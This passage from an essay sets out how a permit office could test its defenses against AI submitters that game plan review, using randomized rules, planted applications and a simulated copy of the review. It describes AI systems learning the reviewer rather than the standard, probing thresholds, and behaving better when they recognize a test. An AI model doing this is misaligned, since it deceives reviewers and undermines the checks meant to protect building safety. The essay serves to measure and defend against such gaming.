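The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has tested the federal health insurance marketplace with fictitious applicants. According to Healthcare Dive, the marketplace approved 19 of 20 for subsidized coverage in 2025, and 18 still had it in September. GAO says the results are illustrative and cannot be generalized to real enrollees. Twenty cases can reveal a serious weakness, but they are too few to estimate how many real applicants exploit it or to compare two remedies.

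### Assigning rules at random

The second test compares two rules on real applications. The office could proceed as follows:

1. Pick one rule to vary, for instance how it chooses the panel.
2. Sort incoming applications into comparable groups, such as garages, houses and large projects.
3. Within each group, let a computer assign each application to one rule or the other.
4. Audit both sets at the same rate, with auditors who don't know which rule applied.
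5. Compare the approval gaps on a date fixed in advance, along with how many attempts honest applicants needed.

An office that approves 800 applications a month and audits 21% of them can tell a 10% gap from a 20% gap in less than three months.

Conferences have shown that institutions can run such an experiment while reviewing real submissions. ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned reviewers from using AI, and the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%.

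In a survey afterward, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI anyway, so the experiment measured the effect of announcing a ban, which is smaller than the effect of a ban that everyone obeys. A permit office also needs to know the effect of the announcement, because its reviewers won't follow every rule either. But the ICML figures don't show whether papers accepted under one policy held up better later.

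Feedback rules are harder to test because AI submitters remember earlier letters. If half of the developer's letters named the fault and half didn't, its AI system would use what it learned from the informative letters in all 40 of its monthly applications, and the two halves would look alike. The office could instead randomize by criterion. Given eight criteria that are easy to fake, it would pick four at random and name faults in those, but give only a broad category for faults in the other four. If the letters made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that the gap would widen more on all four named criteria than on any of the others.

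The office should make this comparison after three months and again after twelve. By the earlier calculation, the AI system needs only about a month longer to learn from broad categories, so any difference may soon disappear.

### Filing against a copy of the gate

In the third test, the office hires an AI submitter and lets it try to learn a copy of the review. This shows what memory adds without putting real buildings at risk:

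1. Build the copy from the real criteria, letter templates and assignment rules, with retired reviewers or AI models as the panel.
2. Run old applications through it and adjust it until its approval rate and the reviewers' disagreements match the office's records.
3. Give two AI submitters the same model, projects and number of filings. Let one keep its memory, and erase the other's after every decision.
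4. Tell both to get their plans approved, without telling them to cheat.
5. Have engineers judge every approved plan against the real standard, without knowing which submitter wrote it.
6. Plot each submitter's approval rate and gap against the number of plans it has filed.
7. Start again with a defense switched on, and repeat every version several times.

If memory raises approvals without widening the gap, the AI system is learning to write better plans. If it also widens the gap, the system is learning the reviewer. The office can then see which defenses keep the gap from widening and which only slow approvals.

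Li and colleagues calibrated their simulated conference in this way before they introduced collusion and sabotage. It accepted 27% of papers, and a second committee would have changed 27% of its decisions, compared with 23% in the real NeurIPS experiment.

The repeats matter because a single run may be a fluke. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research community with language models. Its comparison of acceptance rates used only one simulated world per condition, so the paper warns that its error bars don't show how much results vary between worlds.

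Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, ran a similar experiment on rejected papers. An AI author that could see its earlier drafts repeatedly revised each paper for an AI reviewer with no memory. The AI author resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in experiments and implementation, but only two of 18 in the underlying idea. Most of that sounds like improvement, but the three versions of the experiment varied the feedback and not the author's access to earlier drafts, so they don't show what that access contributed.

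### Consent, leaks and recognition

Planted applications take up reviewers' time and deceive them. The BMJ trial had ethics committee approval, and its reviewers agreed to take part and knew which papers were tests. Only 48% of eligible reviewers agreed, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed. A test that relies on volunteers may therefore overstate how well a gate works.

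The permit office could tell all 60 reviewers at the start of the year that it will file some planted plans, without saying when. It should also promise not to discipline anyone over the results. Telling reviewers may not change their performance much, because one group in the 1998 trial didn't know about the study, and performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

Reviewers may find out which cases are planted. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that screeners caught more in covert checkpoint tests run by their own airports than in tests run by headquarters staff. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said that his colleagues often recognized tests because the officials always used the same bag. TSA's inspection office now tells an airport's security director about a test only just before it starts, tests several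 checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round.

Some of the BMJ's reviewers searched the literature and found that their papers were altered versions of published ones. Permit reviewers could look up the plot or the engineer in the same way, so the office would need real landowners and engineers to lend their names, or could use the city's own buildings. It should use each planted plan only once and keep it out of public records, because AI submitters could study it there. Litvak published his test papers because he thought other researchers could easily make new ones, but he accepted that the published papers would no longer be useful as a test.

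AI submitters may also recognize a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The office can compare the gap in the copy with the gap among real applications from the same AI system. If the real gap is much wider, it should trust the audits over the copy.

### A one-year plan for the permit office

The office shouldn't introduce every defense for everyone at once, because then it couldn't tell which one had worked. From January to March, it changes only the audit rate, measures the approval gap and runs the AI submitters against the copy. The detector runs in the background, and a person reads whatever it flags.

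In April the office starts the other three defenses, each for a separately drawn random half of the applications, criteria or plots. It files 160 planted plans between April and September and decides in December what to keep:

| Defense | Rule for the year | The office drops it if |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Broad categories on four easily faked criteria, named faults on four others | After three months, frequent filers' gap has widened as much on the first four as on the others |
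| Reviewer assignment | Panels drawn by lot for half of the applications | They catch at least 15 percentage points fewer planted defects than the other panels |
| Deep audits | 21% of applications | Auditors expose fewer than 48% of gamed test cases |
| Cap | Two refilings a year on half of the plots | More than 10% of the plans it blocks meet the standard |
| Probing detector | Flags go to a person | Fewer than one flag in ten holds up |

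The figure for reviewer assignment is based on the sample size, because a difference of less than about 15 points between two groups of 80 could easily be due to chance.

The figure for audits comes from the earlier deterrence formula. With a penalty nine times the gain, auditing 21% of applications deters gaming only if auditors expose at least 48% of the gaming in the applications they audit. Below that, the office would have to audit more applications or audit them better. It could measure the exposure rate to within about 15 percentage points by filing applications for about 40 city-owned buildings whose drains are smaller than the paperwork claims.

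The cap should block very few plans that meet the standard. If panels wrongly reject such a plan 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, only one in 1,000 would fail three times in a row. If more than 10% of the blocked plans meet the standard, the reviewers are probably repeating the same mistake, and the cap is keeping applicants from getting it corrected. The office would have to audit every blocked plan to measure that share.

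Based on the earlier example, about 31% of the detector's flags should be right, so if only 10% are, that would be a clear failure. The office can also insert simulated probing campaigns into last year's records and count how many the detector finds before the tenth filing, by which point an AI system would have learned one threshold.

The city council should approve all five figures before January. Otherwise, the people who designed a defense could explain away a bad result in December.
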